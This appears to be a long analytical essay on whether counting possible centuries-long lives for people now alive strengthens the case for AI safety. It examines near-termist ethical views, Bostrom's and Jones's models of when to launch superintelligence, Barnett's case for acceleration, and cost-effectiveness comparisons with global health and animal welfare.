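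Thornley uses fission to argue against person-affecting views in general. Suppose humans split in two every 70 years, with one half dying soon afterwards and the other living until the next split. If the successors count as existing people, these views could require the present generation to give up nearly everything that makes life good for a tiny increase in the chance of a long future. Thornley puts the threshold for that increase at eight in ten million, but his figures of eight billion people now and a hundred quadrillion later lives imply eight in a hundred million. If the successors don't count, these views give no weight to people who are connected to someone alive today in every way that could matter for survival.

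A defender could escape the charge by refusing to add up welfare, by rejecting expected value, or by denying that we must always do what is best. But the long-life argument also multiplies an uncertain benefit by its probability, so a defender who rejects expected value loses much of the reason to give weight to a 5% chance of living for centuries.

Counting only living people therefore sets no upper limit on how speculative the benefits can be. Someone who uses this reply to include a 5% chance of living 1,400 years, which adds 68 years to life expectancy, needs a reason to leave out a one-in-a-million chance of living a billion years, which adds 1,000. The obvious reason is that the evidence for the billion years is far worse. That is a sensible reason, but the evidence for the 1,400 years then has to meet the same standard.

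### Whether the question can wait

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that prudential longtermism makes no practical difference, because anyone alive today will find out within a normal lifespan whether life extension has arrived, and almost any decision about the years after 2126 can wait until then. The critic thought waiting would lose very little, whereas planning now for a life of 1,000 years may waste part of a life of 80.

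This is convincing for most decisions, since nobody needs to choose a career or a savings plan now for the year 2400. Preventing extinction is different because nobody can do it later, and the critic accepts that extinction and death are exceptions. If dangerous AI might arrive in 20 years and good evidence about rejuvenation will take 30, people who wait for the evidence will get it only if others have prevented the catastrophe. So people have to decide how much to spend on prevention using today's p, despite its wide range.

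The critic also argued that keeping someone alive over the next century is an ordinary short-term act, even if it makes later centuries possible. A month's food could likewise be credited with all the decades that follow, but only if the person keeps eating. Preventing an AI catastrophe gives people 1,400 years only if they survive every later danger. An estimate of L that allows for those dangers, as the one-in-six figure does, already deals with most of this problem. But calling the act short-term does not change what determines its value. If longer lives account for most of the loss from a catastrophe, the estimate still depends mainly on conditions after 2126, as a longtermist's estimate does.

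### Near-termists who count only some people

The long-life argument is consistent with every common person-affecting view, because living people exist whether or not a catastrophe comes and so count on all of these views. Presentists and necessitarians both count everyone now alive. Thornley also describes actualists, who count everyone who does or will actually exist, and comparativists, who leave out people who exist in only one of the two outcomes being compared. Others hold that we should minimise harm, and that nobody can suffer harm in an outcome where they do not exist.

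The views differ on whether the lives of extra people count. On a symmetric view, these lives do not matter, whether good or bad. Many people find this implausible, since it gives no reason to prevent a huge number of awful lives. Asymmetric views therefore count extra bad lives but not extra good ones. Someone who holds an asymmetric view has to consider the distant future, because human survival will probably lead to some bad lives. If humanity lasted a million years, with ten billion lives of 73 years each century, and one life in a thousand was bad, there would be 7.3 trillion bad life-years. Living people would lose 0.32 trillion ordinary life-years in an AI catastrophe, plus another 0.54 trillion if they had a 5% chance of living 1,400 years. On Thornley's "hard" and "soft" views, enough good lives can make up for the bad ones, but on his "very hard" views they cannot. Someone with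 a very hard asymmetric view might have to conclude that extinction was for the best, even after counting the longer lives that people now alive could have.

Other near-termists give special weight to their contemporaries without denying that future people matter. Riedener argues that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. This is a reason to give less weight to strangers born in 2300, but not to a friend who is still alive then. People who share this view can use the long-life argument, although Riedener adds that we should plausibly do much more for the far future than we do now.

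Counting only living people also leaves open what is good for them. Several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but thought that voters and governments give little weight to people who may exist in the distant future. Someone who counts these preferences has a reason to care about later generations even if p is zero. That reason is weaker than the one the total view gives, because it depends on how much living people care.

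Another reader pointed out that AI could lead to something worse than everyone's death, such as a few people holding permanent power over the rest. Longer lives would make that outcome worse, so a calculation that includes centuries of good life should also include centuries of bad life. If people lived for 1,400 years in conditions as bad as a good life is good, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of this outcome would cancel a one-point increase in the chance of success.

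Near-termists whose concern is whom to count can use the argument consistently, as long as they apply it to bad outcomes as well as good ones. But at a high p, they become longtermists by Greaves and MacAskill's definition, because most of the value they hope to save lies more than 100 years away. They can still reject the total view, but they can no longer say that their case for AI safety doesn't depend on the far future.

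### Near-termists who give less weight to later years

As shown earlier, an annual discount rate removes most of the value that longer lives add. *Towards a weaker longtermism* identifies strong near-termism with strict exponential discounting, which implies that we should do roughly nothing about the long-term future. Someone who holds this view has to discount a living person's distant years in the same way. The table uses the constant-hazard model, with 40 ordinary years and a 10% chance of a life without ageing, in which life expectancy is 1,400 years.

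| Weight of a later year | Ordinary life | Life without ageing | Expected loss at p = 10% | Increase due to longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a year now | 40 | 1,400 | 176 | 340% |
| Full weight until year 100, then none | 37 | 97 | 43 | 16% |
| 1% less each year | 29 | 93 | 35 | 23% |
| 3% less each year | 18 | 33 | 20 | 8% |

The 1% row also applies to someone who cares less about their later selves because their psychological links to them fade. Even if a cure for ageing were certain, a discount rate above about 0.6% a year would put most of the value of a 1,400-year life within its first century. Someone who discounts at 3% can cite longer lives without contradiction, but those longer lives add only 8% to the case. It would be inconsistent to count 1,400 years at full weight while discounting the welfare of future generations.

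### Near-termists who want better evidence

The reply helps least on the third ground, Berger's doubt about working without feedback, because that doubt applies to any distant benefit, whoever receives it. Researchers could learn within a few years whether a treatment lowers the death rate of old mice, but they cannot learn in advance whether billions of people will get the treatment and then live safely for centuries.

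This ground may also be the most defensible reason to reject longtermism. Wilkinson asks us to compare two futures. In the first, people now have great lives and later generations have lives that are merely okay. In the second, people now have okay lives, and a much larger number of later people, who would not exist in the first, have great lives. The second has more total welfare, higher average welfare and less inequality. A critic who denies that it is better has to hold that something else matters more. Setiya and Plant appeal to the fact that the first future is better for some people and worse for nobody, since its later generations would not otherwise exist. Wilkinson suspects that rejecting longtermism this way has worse drawbacks than accepting it, and that critics would do better to dispute the facts about what we can achieve. If so, the best objection to longtermism also applies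 to the long-life assumption.

Someone who makes that objection can still use part of the argument. The case for a few extra decades is based on animal experiments and the record of ordinary medicine, and including those decades adds about eight years per person. Including a 1% chance of 250 years adds about two. Near-termists who want good evidence can include these amounts, but they can't insist on trials for every claim about future generations and then accept a 30% chance of living 1,400 years because of forecasts about AI. They might reasonably trust predictions about the next few centuries more than predictions about the next million years, which would justify a smaller discount for uncertainty on longer lives, but they would still need some discount.

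### Near-termists who refuse to add up small benefits

Some critics reject longtermism because it adds up small benefits to a great many people until they outweigh a large benefit to a few. Curran, in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that longtermism conflicts with plausible forms of scepticism about this kind of adding up. Counting longer lives may not answer the objection, even though each person would then lose far more in a catastrophe. Lewis's project cuts the year's risk of extinction by 1.3 in a million, which gives the average person an expected 22 minutes of ordinary life, or about 16 hours if everyone could live for 1,400 years. Saving a child from malaria gives that child about 70 years, so someone who compares what each individual stands to gain will still help the child.

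The result can change if the critic looks at what each victim would actually lose. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that a person-affecting view that tells us to minimise the strongest complaint would lead to longtermism, since the strongest complaints would come from people who could have lived a very long time. An anti-aggregationist can therefore use the long-life argument only by judging complaints by the size of the possible loss, without discounting for how unlikely that loss is.

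### People with mixed reasons

Many near-termists hold several of these views at once, or are unsure which is right. The long-life argument is weaker for someone only partly convinced by person-affecting ethics than for someone certain of it. If a partly convinced person gives the total view a 1% chance of being correct and weighs each moral view by its probability, which is a disputed method, then Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of a hundred trillion future lives would be worth 73 trillion life-years. Giving everyone alive today a 1,400-year life with certainty would be worth 11 trillion.

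The long-life argument therefore matters most to people who are almost sure that only existing people count, give full weight to existing people's distant years, and accept medical forecasts that nobody can yet test. The reply that the people whose lives would be extended are already alive supports only the first commitment.

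## The same assumption as a reason to build AI sooner

Anyone who counts the centuries that living people would lose in an AI catastrophe also has to count the centuries lost by people who die before a cure for ageing arrives. If success with AI would have given each of them another 1,400 years, each loses as much by dying during a delay as a person would lose in a catastrophe. The long-life assumption is therefore a reason both to make AI safer and to build it sooner. Which reason is stronger depends mostly on how much each year of waiting reduces the risk.

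*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* works through this trade-off in the most detail. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that could kill them at once, but who will die of the disease a little later without it. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play is safe.

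### Building it now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, described earlier, launching superintelligence at once is better than never launching it if the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%. More generally, the limit is 1 − R/V, where V is the number of years an average person can expect if the launch succeeds. If AI adds only 20 years, so that V is 60, the limit is 33%. It rises to 67% if life after AI is also twice as good, and to 93% if it is ten times as good.

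The table also allows for uncertainty about longer lives, using the ranges for p and L from the discussion of medical evidence.

| Assumption about longer lives | Expected years after success (V) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, certain | 1,400 | 97% |
| Centuries, high estimate (30% chance of 1,400) | 448 | 91% |
| 60 years, certain | 60 | 33% |
| Centuries, middle estimate (5% chance of 400) | 58 | 31% |
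| A few extra decades, middle estimate (40% chance of 60) | 48 | 17% |
| Centuries, low estimate (1% chance of 250) | 42 | 5% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% would rather launch than never launch on every line except the last. But never launching is a weak alternative, and the practical question is how long to wait. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone and want a treaty of unlimited duration against it, seem to favour building it eventually.

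### How long to wait

In Bostrom's timing model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at a constant rate m₀. After a successful launch the death rate drops to m₁. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The top line is the death rate that AI would remove, so waiting makes less sense when more people are dying. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at 0.07%. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and people should launch once the risk is below about 19%.

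Starting from a 20% risk, that means waiting eight months. Starting from 50%, it means 9.4 years. The best delay is shorter when research is either very slow or very fast. At a 50% starting risk, people should launch at once if research removes only 1% of the risk a year, because waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths. If research removes 90% a year, they should wait 1.7 years, after which little risk remains. (A reader on LessWrong who rebuilt the model found a copying error in one extreme case, where a wait of 14.3 years should be 31.4. The formula confirms the correction.)

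Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table shows their effect when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| What the model includes | Best delay from a 20% risk | Best delay from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% annual discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, and life after AI twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
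| The same, with extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting changes the now-or-never choice far more than it changes these delays. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. If research made no progress, someone who discounted at that rate and put the risk at 50% would never launch.

The most detailed model assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. In one version they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% for the next year, after which progress slows to 5% and then 2%. The best pause before deployment is then about four months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. If people can also choose how quickly to develop the system, they should often build it fast and then pause, a strategy Bostrom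 summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if the system would otherwise arrive in five years and the risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which still deploys it 3.7 years before it would have arrived.

Delays do much less harm if medicine improves without superintelligence. In the same version of the model, with a 50% starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates drop to those of healthy 20-year-olds before deployment. It grows to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. One critic on LessWrong complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although Bostrom estimates almost everything else. In reply to another reader, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing bodies for later revival, would justify slower AI development, but he thought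 progress on ageing had been slow and few people wanted to be frozen.

### What a year of delay costs

A constant 2.5% yearly death rate gives the right average lifespan but puts the deaths too early. At that rate, about 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would die in the next year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites 170,000 deaths a day, which implies 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of humanity. Over ten years, 22% of people would die in the model, compared with about 7% at today's rate. The error does not affect the now-or-never rule, which uses only the average lifespan, but it makes waiting look much worse than it is.

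Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives in expectation. If every life counts equally, a one-year delay during which 62 million people die, as they would at today's death rate, has to cut the risk by about 0.75 points to break even. At Bostrom's death rate, it has to cut the risk by 2.5 points. Both numbers fall slightly in a fuller calculation, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died anyway, either from a failed launch or in accidents after a successful one. With a 10% initial risk, the required cuts are 0.6 points at today's death rate and 2.2 points at Bostrom's.

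These figures still assume that a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 years. The table relaxes that assumption, again for a 10% risk.

| Chance and length of a longer life | Cut needed if 2.5% die each year | Cut needed if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, 1,400 years | 2.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 10% chance, 1,400 years | 1.7 points | 0.4 points |
| 5% chance, 400 years | 0.5 points | None |

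A lower p weakens the case for speed more than the case for caution. A catastrophe takes away people's ordinary years as well as any extra ones, while a delay takes away only the extra ones, because the people who die during it would have died then anyway without AI. In the bottom row, at today's death rate, a year's wait is slightly better than no wait even if researchers achieve nothing in that year. Everyone gets another safe year, which slightly outweighs the small chance of a long life lost by those who die during the wait. This would not hold for an indefinite wait, because the death rate among people now alive rises as they get older.

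The correction also changes the best delays in Bostrom's basic model. The next table uses his formula with a 20% starting risk and certain 1,400-year lives.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay in the paper | Best delay at today's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | About 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

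The 11 years would be somewhat shorter if the calculation accounted for people ageing while they wait. Even so, someone who cares only about people alive today and is sure that AI will cure ageing could reasonably support a pause of several years. The models with several stages of research use the same 2.5% rate, so their recommended pauses are probably too short as well.

Other dangers strengthen the case against waiting if successful AI would remove them. Adding a 0.18% yearly chance of some other catastrophe, equivalent to one in six per century, raises the required cut from 0.6 to about 0.8 points. Bostrom also lists ways an attempted pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later ones, shift the work to less careful countries or to the military, or let computing power build up until progress resumes in a dangerous rush. He thinks the least harmful pause is one in which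 a leading company uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, because it would end automatically when the others catch up. These risks are reasons to doubt that a real pause would achieve the safety gains in the formula, and they apply whether or not anyone lives longer.

### Young and old want different delays

An average hides a conflict between generations over when to launch. At the adult death rates described earlier, a 30-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying this year, a 50-year-old about 0.4%, and an 80-year-old about 5%. Suppose research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year and a successful launch would give each of them 1,400 years of life. For their own sake, the 80-year-old should want to launch as soon as the risk is below about 33%, and the 50-year-old only once it is below about 3%. The 30-year-old loses nothing by waiting another year, since a cure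 for ageing could hardly lower a death rate already so low.

Bostrom reaches the same conclusion about the old and the sick, and adds that people with a poor quality of life have less to lose. He also argues that a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour an earlier launch. The average person in a poor country has fewer years left than the average person in a rich one, despite being younger. But this argument depends on the treatment reaching poor people soon after it reaches rich ones, which the history of HIV medicine gives reason to doubt. If the treatment took 27 years to reach poor people, many of those whose short remaining lives justified the earlier launch would die before it arrived.

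### How longer lives change the risk an economist would accept

Charles Jones reaches a similar result by a different method. In his simplest model, using AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times average yearly consumption, and that multiple rises as people get richer, so the gamble gets less attractive over time and people should eventually stop. Jones calculates that if the benefit of extra consumption fades slowly, they should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit fades faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start.

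Longer lives remove this reluctance. Extra consumption matters less as people get richer, whereas extra years are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. This explains the jump in acceptable risk described earlier, which Jones rounds to a rise from 4% to 25% or more in an article by the Stanford economics institute SIEPR. In a rough calculation, a 1% yearly chance of death and a 1% discount rate give 50 discounted years of life, and halving the chance of death gives 67. A 25% risk of extinction would cancel that gain, so people would accept a risk of up to 25% even if AI did not make them any richer. With a discount rate of −0.45%, the same calculation gives 91%, which matches the highest figure in Jones's paper. So nearly all of the tolerance for risk in that case comes from the assumption about mortality.

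The result depends on how the planner compares individual deaths with extinction. According to notes on a talk by Jones published by Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton economics webinar series, a total utilitarian planner in the model treats the death of 10% of people as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths involved would accept less risk. Jones also assumes that AI is certain to halve mortality if it doesn't kill everyone. Anyone who puts the chance of this at 10% or 20% should accept a risk much closer to 4% than to 25%.

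### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) argues that only short-term consequences are predictable enough to guide decisions. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, so in his view nobody can claim to know what slowing AI down will do over a billion. He also argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own, so its victims would be the eight billion people alive at the time, not the later generations that longtermists count. He therefore weighs those eight billion lives against the lives that AI could save, relying on the point made earlier that an AI capable enough to cause extinction could also transform medicine.

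Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because, by his count, nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. At the present death rate the number is closer to 620 million. Both judgements are still right, since a one-year delay needs to cut the risk by about 0.6 points to be justified, and a ten-year delay by about six. But most realistic proposals would fall between his two examples. His conclusion that AI should go faster therefore depends on two further claims, that the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He supports both claims with the history of cars, aircraft and anaesthetics, which became safer through wide use. An error with those technologies killed a limited number of people, and engineers could learn from it.

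The largest benefit in Barnett's comparison also fails his own test. To count centuries of life for everyone who dies during a delay, he has to predict that AI will cure ageing, that the cure will reach most of the world, and that those people will then live safely for hundreds of years. That forecast extends much further into the future than forecasts of the effects of housing policies, on which he says experts disagree. Charlie Guthmann, a reader of his essay, objected that it is inconsistent to call the harms unpredictable and treat the benefits as guaranteed. Guthmann noted that today's widely used diabetes and weight-loss drugs took about half a century to develop.

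Barnett's reply to another reader makes the forecast look even less certain. The reader had suggested speeding up specialised medical AI while slowing down general systems. Barnett answered that medical AI alone would probably not reverse ageing, because new treatments need whole industries to make and deliver them. For example, more medical research in 1925 could not have produced widespread MRI scanners without large plants for making liquid helium. This is a good argument that general AI would do more for medicine than specialised AI, but it also implies more steps between building a capable system and getting a treatment to billions of people.

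If Barnett applied his standard consistently, he would count only the next 30 years or so. The average person alive today can expect to live through about 26 or 27 of those years without AI. Ending ageing immediately for everyone would add only three or four years within that period, so the highest acceptable risk on the now-or-never rule would fall from 97% to just over 10%. Barnett could still favour acceleration, because he thinks the risk is far below that. He could also count the prosperity that AI might bring. If it made those 30 years twice as good, the limit would rise above 50%, though Jones's results suggest that people who are already rich gain much less than that from extra consumption. Either way, the argument would not depend on centuries of life.

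Barnett's point about equal powers of harm and benefit also needs qualifying. Another reader noted that curing ageing is a narrow goal that someone has to aim at, whereas destroying humanity could be a side effect of pursuing almost any goal on a large enough scale. The fact that a system could do both is no reason to think the two are equally likely.

### Objections to the timing models

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for many years, finds it strange that Bostrom, who did so much to make people care about future generations, now leaves them out of a calculation about extinction. Like the readers mentioned earlier, Häggström also objects that the calculation ignores much of what people want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, but a plausible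 one. He concludes that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

Bostrom only partly answers this point. When a LessWrong reader made a related complaint, he replied that although a patient decides whether to have an operation, someone can still set out the trade-offs to inform the choice. This describes the paper fairly, since it says that its models do not by themselves support any policy. But the analogy works less well for a decision that a few companies might make for everyone, because the 30-year-old and the 80-year-old prefer different launch dates and cannot both get their choice.

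Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the sharpest criticism of the ethical starting point. He compared it to advising someone who is willing to kill others to avoid dying, and called that goal "deeply sociopathic". He added that the same analysis would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality. He is partly right, since under the formula a generation with 40 years left would accept a 3% risk of human extinction for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,400-year lives. Another reader replied that many people hold person-affecting views because they think helping those who exist is what altruism requires, and that this is not selfish.

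Bostrom treats the person-affecting stance as only one component of a fuller moral view. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also pointed out that his earlier papers had worked out what follows from counting all future people, a view even further from how governments behave than the person-affecting one. Habryka replied that voters and governments do care about the future, as their plans for nuclear waste show, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Habryka also complained that the paper often drops its qualifications, for instance by calling surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only on a person-affecting view. This complaint seems right. The introduction and the conclusion both state that the analysis is limited to existing people, but a reader who sees only the slogans would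 not know that.

One commenter calculated how much a modest concern for future generations would delay launch in Bostrom's basic model. With a 20% risk and research that removes 10% of it each year, launching after eight months gives people 1,120 expected years of life. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations would wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,000 more. People would wait roughly as long for purely selfish reasons at today's death rate, so correcting the death rate in the model delays launch about as much as adding this concern for future generations.

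In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the share of humanity that the launch would kill. A reader objected that the now-or-never rule would then favour killing 97% of people with certainty to give the rest 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find horrifying. Bostrom replied that the 97% comes only from his simplest model and shows when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. His later models include the declining value of extra years, and he added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. The reader answered that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. The disagreement is about whether adding up life-years can justify a great many deaths. People who think it cannot will reject the now-or-never rule at any value of L, but should then be equally unwilling to use total life-years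 to show how much is at stake in preventing a catastrophe.

### Safety work that causes no delay

None of this weakens the case for safety work that leaves the launch date alone. Such work makes success more likely without delaying AI for anyone who is dying now, so longer lives only strengthen the case for it. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 20% risk of catastrophe and certain 1,400-year lives if AI succeeds, people who launch at the best time can expect to live about 1,120 years if research removes 10% of the remaining risk a year. If it removes 50% a year, they can expect about 1,270 years, even though they wait two years longer to launch. In other cases, faster safety research can bring the launch forward. Someone who wants AI soon in order to live longer therefore has a strong reason to fund safety research.

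The same reasoning holds without any life extension. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that in most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. In the United States that would be around $300 billion a year. Longer lives could only increase the amount, provided the money goes to research and does not slow development.

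Much safety work lies between research that causes no delay and a long pause. A company that tests a model for an extra month before releasing it delays the benefits by a month. At today's death rate, if the risk is 10% and safe AI is certain to bring 1,400-year lives, that month has to cut the risk by about 0.05 percentage points to be worthwhile. Testing with a reasonable chance of finding a fatal flaw would easily be worth the delay. A ten-year moratorium with no research programme probably would not be, unless its supporters gave little credence to a cure for ageing or cared about more than the people now alive.

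## How far longer lives should move the ranking of causes

Counting longer lives can make the loss from an AI catastrophe several times larger. This strengthens the case for giving to AI safety instead of malaria nets or farmed animals, but by less than the larger loss alone suggests, because a child who escapes malaria might also live to receive a treatment for ageing. A fair comparison first ranks the causes using ordinary lifespans, then adds the extra years wherever they apply.

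### What the causes cost without life extension

A 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post compared causes by cost per life saved, counting only people alive at the time. The estimates were $375 for AI safety, $450 for farmed animal campaigns (for a benefit as large as saving a human life), $1,000 for pandemic prevention, $1,250 for preventing nuclear war, and $4,500 for global health. The author thought these estimates were too rough to separate causes that differ by a factor of ten or even a hundred, and concluded that anyone who strongly prioritises existential risk may need to care about future people.

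The AI figure assumes that an extra $100 million a year for 30 years would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a hundredth. If the risk starts at 10%, this $3 billion lowers it by a tenth of a percentage point and saves 8 million of 8 billion people in expectation. The author took the hundredth from an older 80,000 Hours article and was unsure whether it meant a hundredth of the existing risk or a full percentage point. A full point would lower the cost to about $38 per life. The pandemic figure is even less certain. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate works out to about $104,000 per life, which the author divided by roughly a hundred, partly because they called their estimate conservative.

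Several readers thought the post made reducing existential risk look too cheap. One guessed that the first billion dollars of spending does 10 to 100 times as much good as the money that follows, which would put further AI safety work at $3,750 to $37,500 per life. Another noticed that the post's range for existential risk in general, $125 to $1,250, came from a proposal about what donors should be willing to pay, which is not evidence that anyone can buy safety at that price. A third pointed out that people alive today will grow older and die while the money is being spent. If a catastrophe came in 20 years, the average person now alive would lose about 21 ordinary years instead of 40.

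The evidence on global health is much firmer. GiveWell (2021) estimated that with $4,500, the Against Malaria Foundation could deliver about 1,001 nets in Guinea. People would use about 795, protecting 1,431 people, of whom about 12 would normally die each year. Trials suggested that nets would lower this to about 11.4. Over the 2.1 years that a net lasts, that comes to 1.3 lives saved, which GiveWell reduced to one because other donors would move some of their money elsewhere in response.

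GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, gives average costs per life saved for 2022 to 2024 of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage childhood vaccination, and $5,500 for mosquito nets. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, the organisation directed $427 million that year and expected to save about 86,000 lives, or about one for every $5,000. The actual cost per life saved was lower, since some of the money went to programmes with other aims.

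GiveWell's grants also have diminishing returns. GiveWell compares grants with a fixed benchmark originally derived from cash transfers to poor households. In 2025 it generally considered grants that did at least 8 times as much good per dollar as the benchmark, and its grants averaged about 16 times. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates 6 times for a typical additional grant. If saving a life costs $4,500 through an average grant, it costs about $12,000 through an additional one. GiveWell expects to make more than $1 billion of grants in 2026 and to keep growing, so the cost could rise further.

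### Counting the child's longer life too

Even before counting longer lives, a comparison between AI safety and global health should account for the years of life saved per death averted. The average victim of an AI catastrophe would lose about 40 ordinary years, while a young child saved from malaria gains about 60, so averting a death through AI safety is worth about 0.67 times as much.

A 10% chance of living 1,400 years raises the average person's loss to the 176 years calculated earlier. If the child has the same chance, saving the child is worth 60 + 0.1 × 1,340, or 194 years. The ratio of the first loss to the second rises to 0.91, an increase of about a third. Someone who counts longer lives only for deaths from AI gets a ratio of 2.9 and concludes that a death from AI matters almost three times as much as a child's.

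| Assumption about longer lives | Years saved per AI death averted | Years saved per child | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| 10% chance, AI victims only | 176 | 60 | 2.9 |
| 10% chance for both | 176 | 194 | 0.91 |
| The same, with a 10% risk that the child dies in an AI catastrophe | 176 | 175 | 1.0 |
| 10% for the average person, 5% for the child | 176 | 127 | 1.4 |
| 10% for the average person, 15% for the child | 176 | 261 | 0.67 |

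The fourth row accounts for the chance that a child saved from malaria this year later dies in an AI catastrophe. A 10% risk takes about a tenth off the value of saving the child. This correction would also raise the ratio without longer lives from 0.67 to 0.74, so longer lives still raise it by only about a third.

The last two rows concern access. A child in a poor country might wait decades for the treatment, as HIV patients did, but could also survive a longer wait than almost anyone else. If the child's youth matters more than the delay caused by poverty, and the child has a 15% chance of getting the treatment, counting longer lives doesn't change the ratio.

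If saving a child costs $4,500, AI safety is more cost-effective when it averts a death for less than $3,000 assuming ordinary lifespans, or for less than about $4,100 if longer lives are counted for both causes. Counting longer lives should therefore change the ranking only for donors whose estimates fall between those two figures. Counting the extra years only for AI safety raises the threshold to $13,200. That error would lead donors to wrongly favor AI safety if they think it costs between $4,100 and $13,200 per death averted, a range that includes some quite ordinary estimates.

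Extending lives by only a few decades barely changes the comparison. If everyone has a 40% chance of living 20 more years, preventing a death from AI saves 48 expected years of life and preventing a child's death saves 68, a ratio of 0.71.

### Where the gain does not cancel

The gain cancels only if the child has about the same chance of a long life as the people whom safety work would save, and that chance depends on whether advanced AI arrives at all. The earlier calculation assumed a 60% chance of no advanced AI, a 30% chance of success and a 10% chance of catastrophe. Suppose that only AI success makes very long lives possible, giving each survivor a 10% chance of living 1,400 years. Safety research that turns a catastrophe into a success still saves 176 years per person. The child can expect 194 years if AI succeeds, 60 if nobody builds it and none in a catastrophe, for an average of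 94. Dividing 176 by 94 gives a ratio of 1.9, compared with 0.74 without longer lives.

This is the strongest reason to think that longer lives favour AI safety over global health. It weakens as advanced AI becomes more likely, and disappears if AI is certain to arrive during the child's life. It also applies only to safety work that preserves the benefits of AI, not to measures that keep anyone from building it.

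In the example of a catastrophe 20 years from now, the delay reduces the loss per person now alive from 40 years to 21 with ordinary lifespans, but only from 176 to 157 with a 10% chance of living 1,400 years. Allowing for a 10% risk that the child dies in the same event, the chance of a longer life raises the ratio of the loss per AI death to the loss per child's death from 0.38 to 0.89. Longer lives therefore answer much of the objection about an ageing population, because most of the years at stake would come after the catastrophe, but they still do not make an AI death count for more than a child's.

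Longer lives don't cancel out when AI safety is compared with campaigns for farmed animals, because those animals gain nothing from a treatment for human ageing. In the 2022 estimates, animal campaigns cost about $7.50 for the equivalent of a year of human life, and AI safety cost $9.40, if saving a life adds 60 years. A 10% chance of 1,400-year lives would cut the AI safety figure to about $2.10 and leave the animal figure unchanged, moving AI safety from slightly behind to well ahead.

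That reversal depends heavily on how much a chicken's suffering counts. The animal estimate weighted animals in proportion to their neuron counts, which one reader called nearly the most pessimistic plausible assumption. The same reader thought work on factory farming could be 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as work on existential risk for someone who ignores future people. A tenfold increase in the animal estimate would make work on animals the more cost-effective of the two again, even after counting longer lives.

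Strict presentists face a different difficulty. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and about two years, so a campaign against cages usually helps later flocks, and a presentist gives those birds no weight. Counting them requires a broader view of who matters, and many such views also count future people.

Very old people may also die too soon to benefit from a life-extending treatment. Without life extension, averting an AI death is worth five times as much as a programme that gives an 80-year-old eight more years. If no treatment can arrive for at least 20 years, the ratio rises to 22, because the 80-year-old still gains only eight years while younger people saved from AI could live to benefit.

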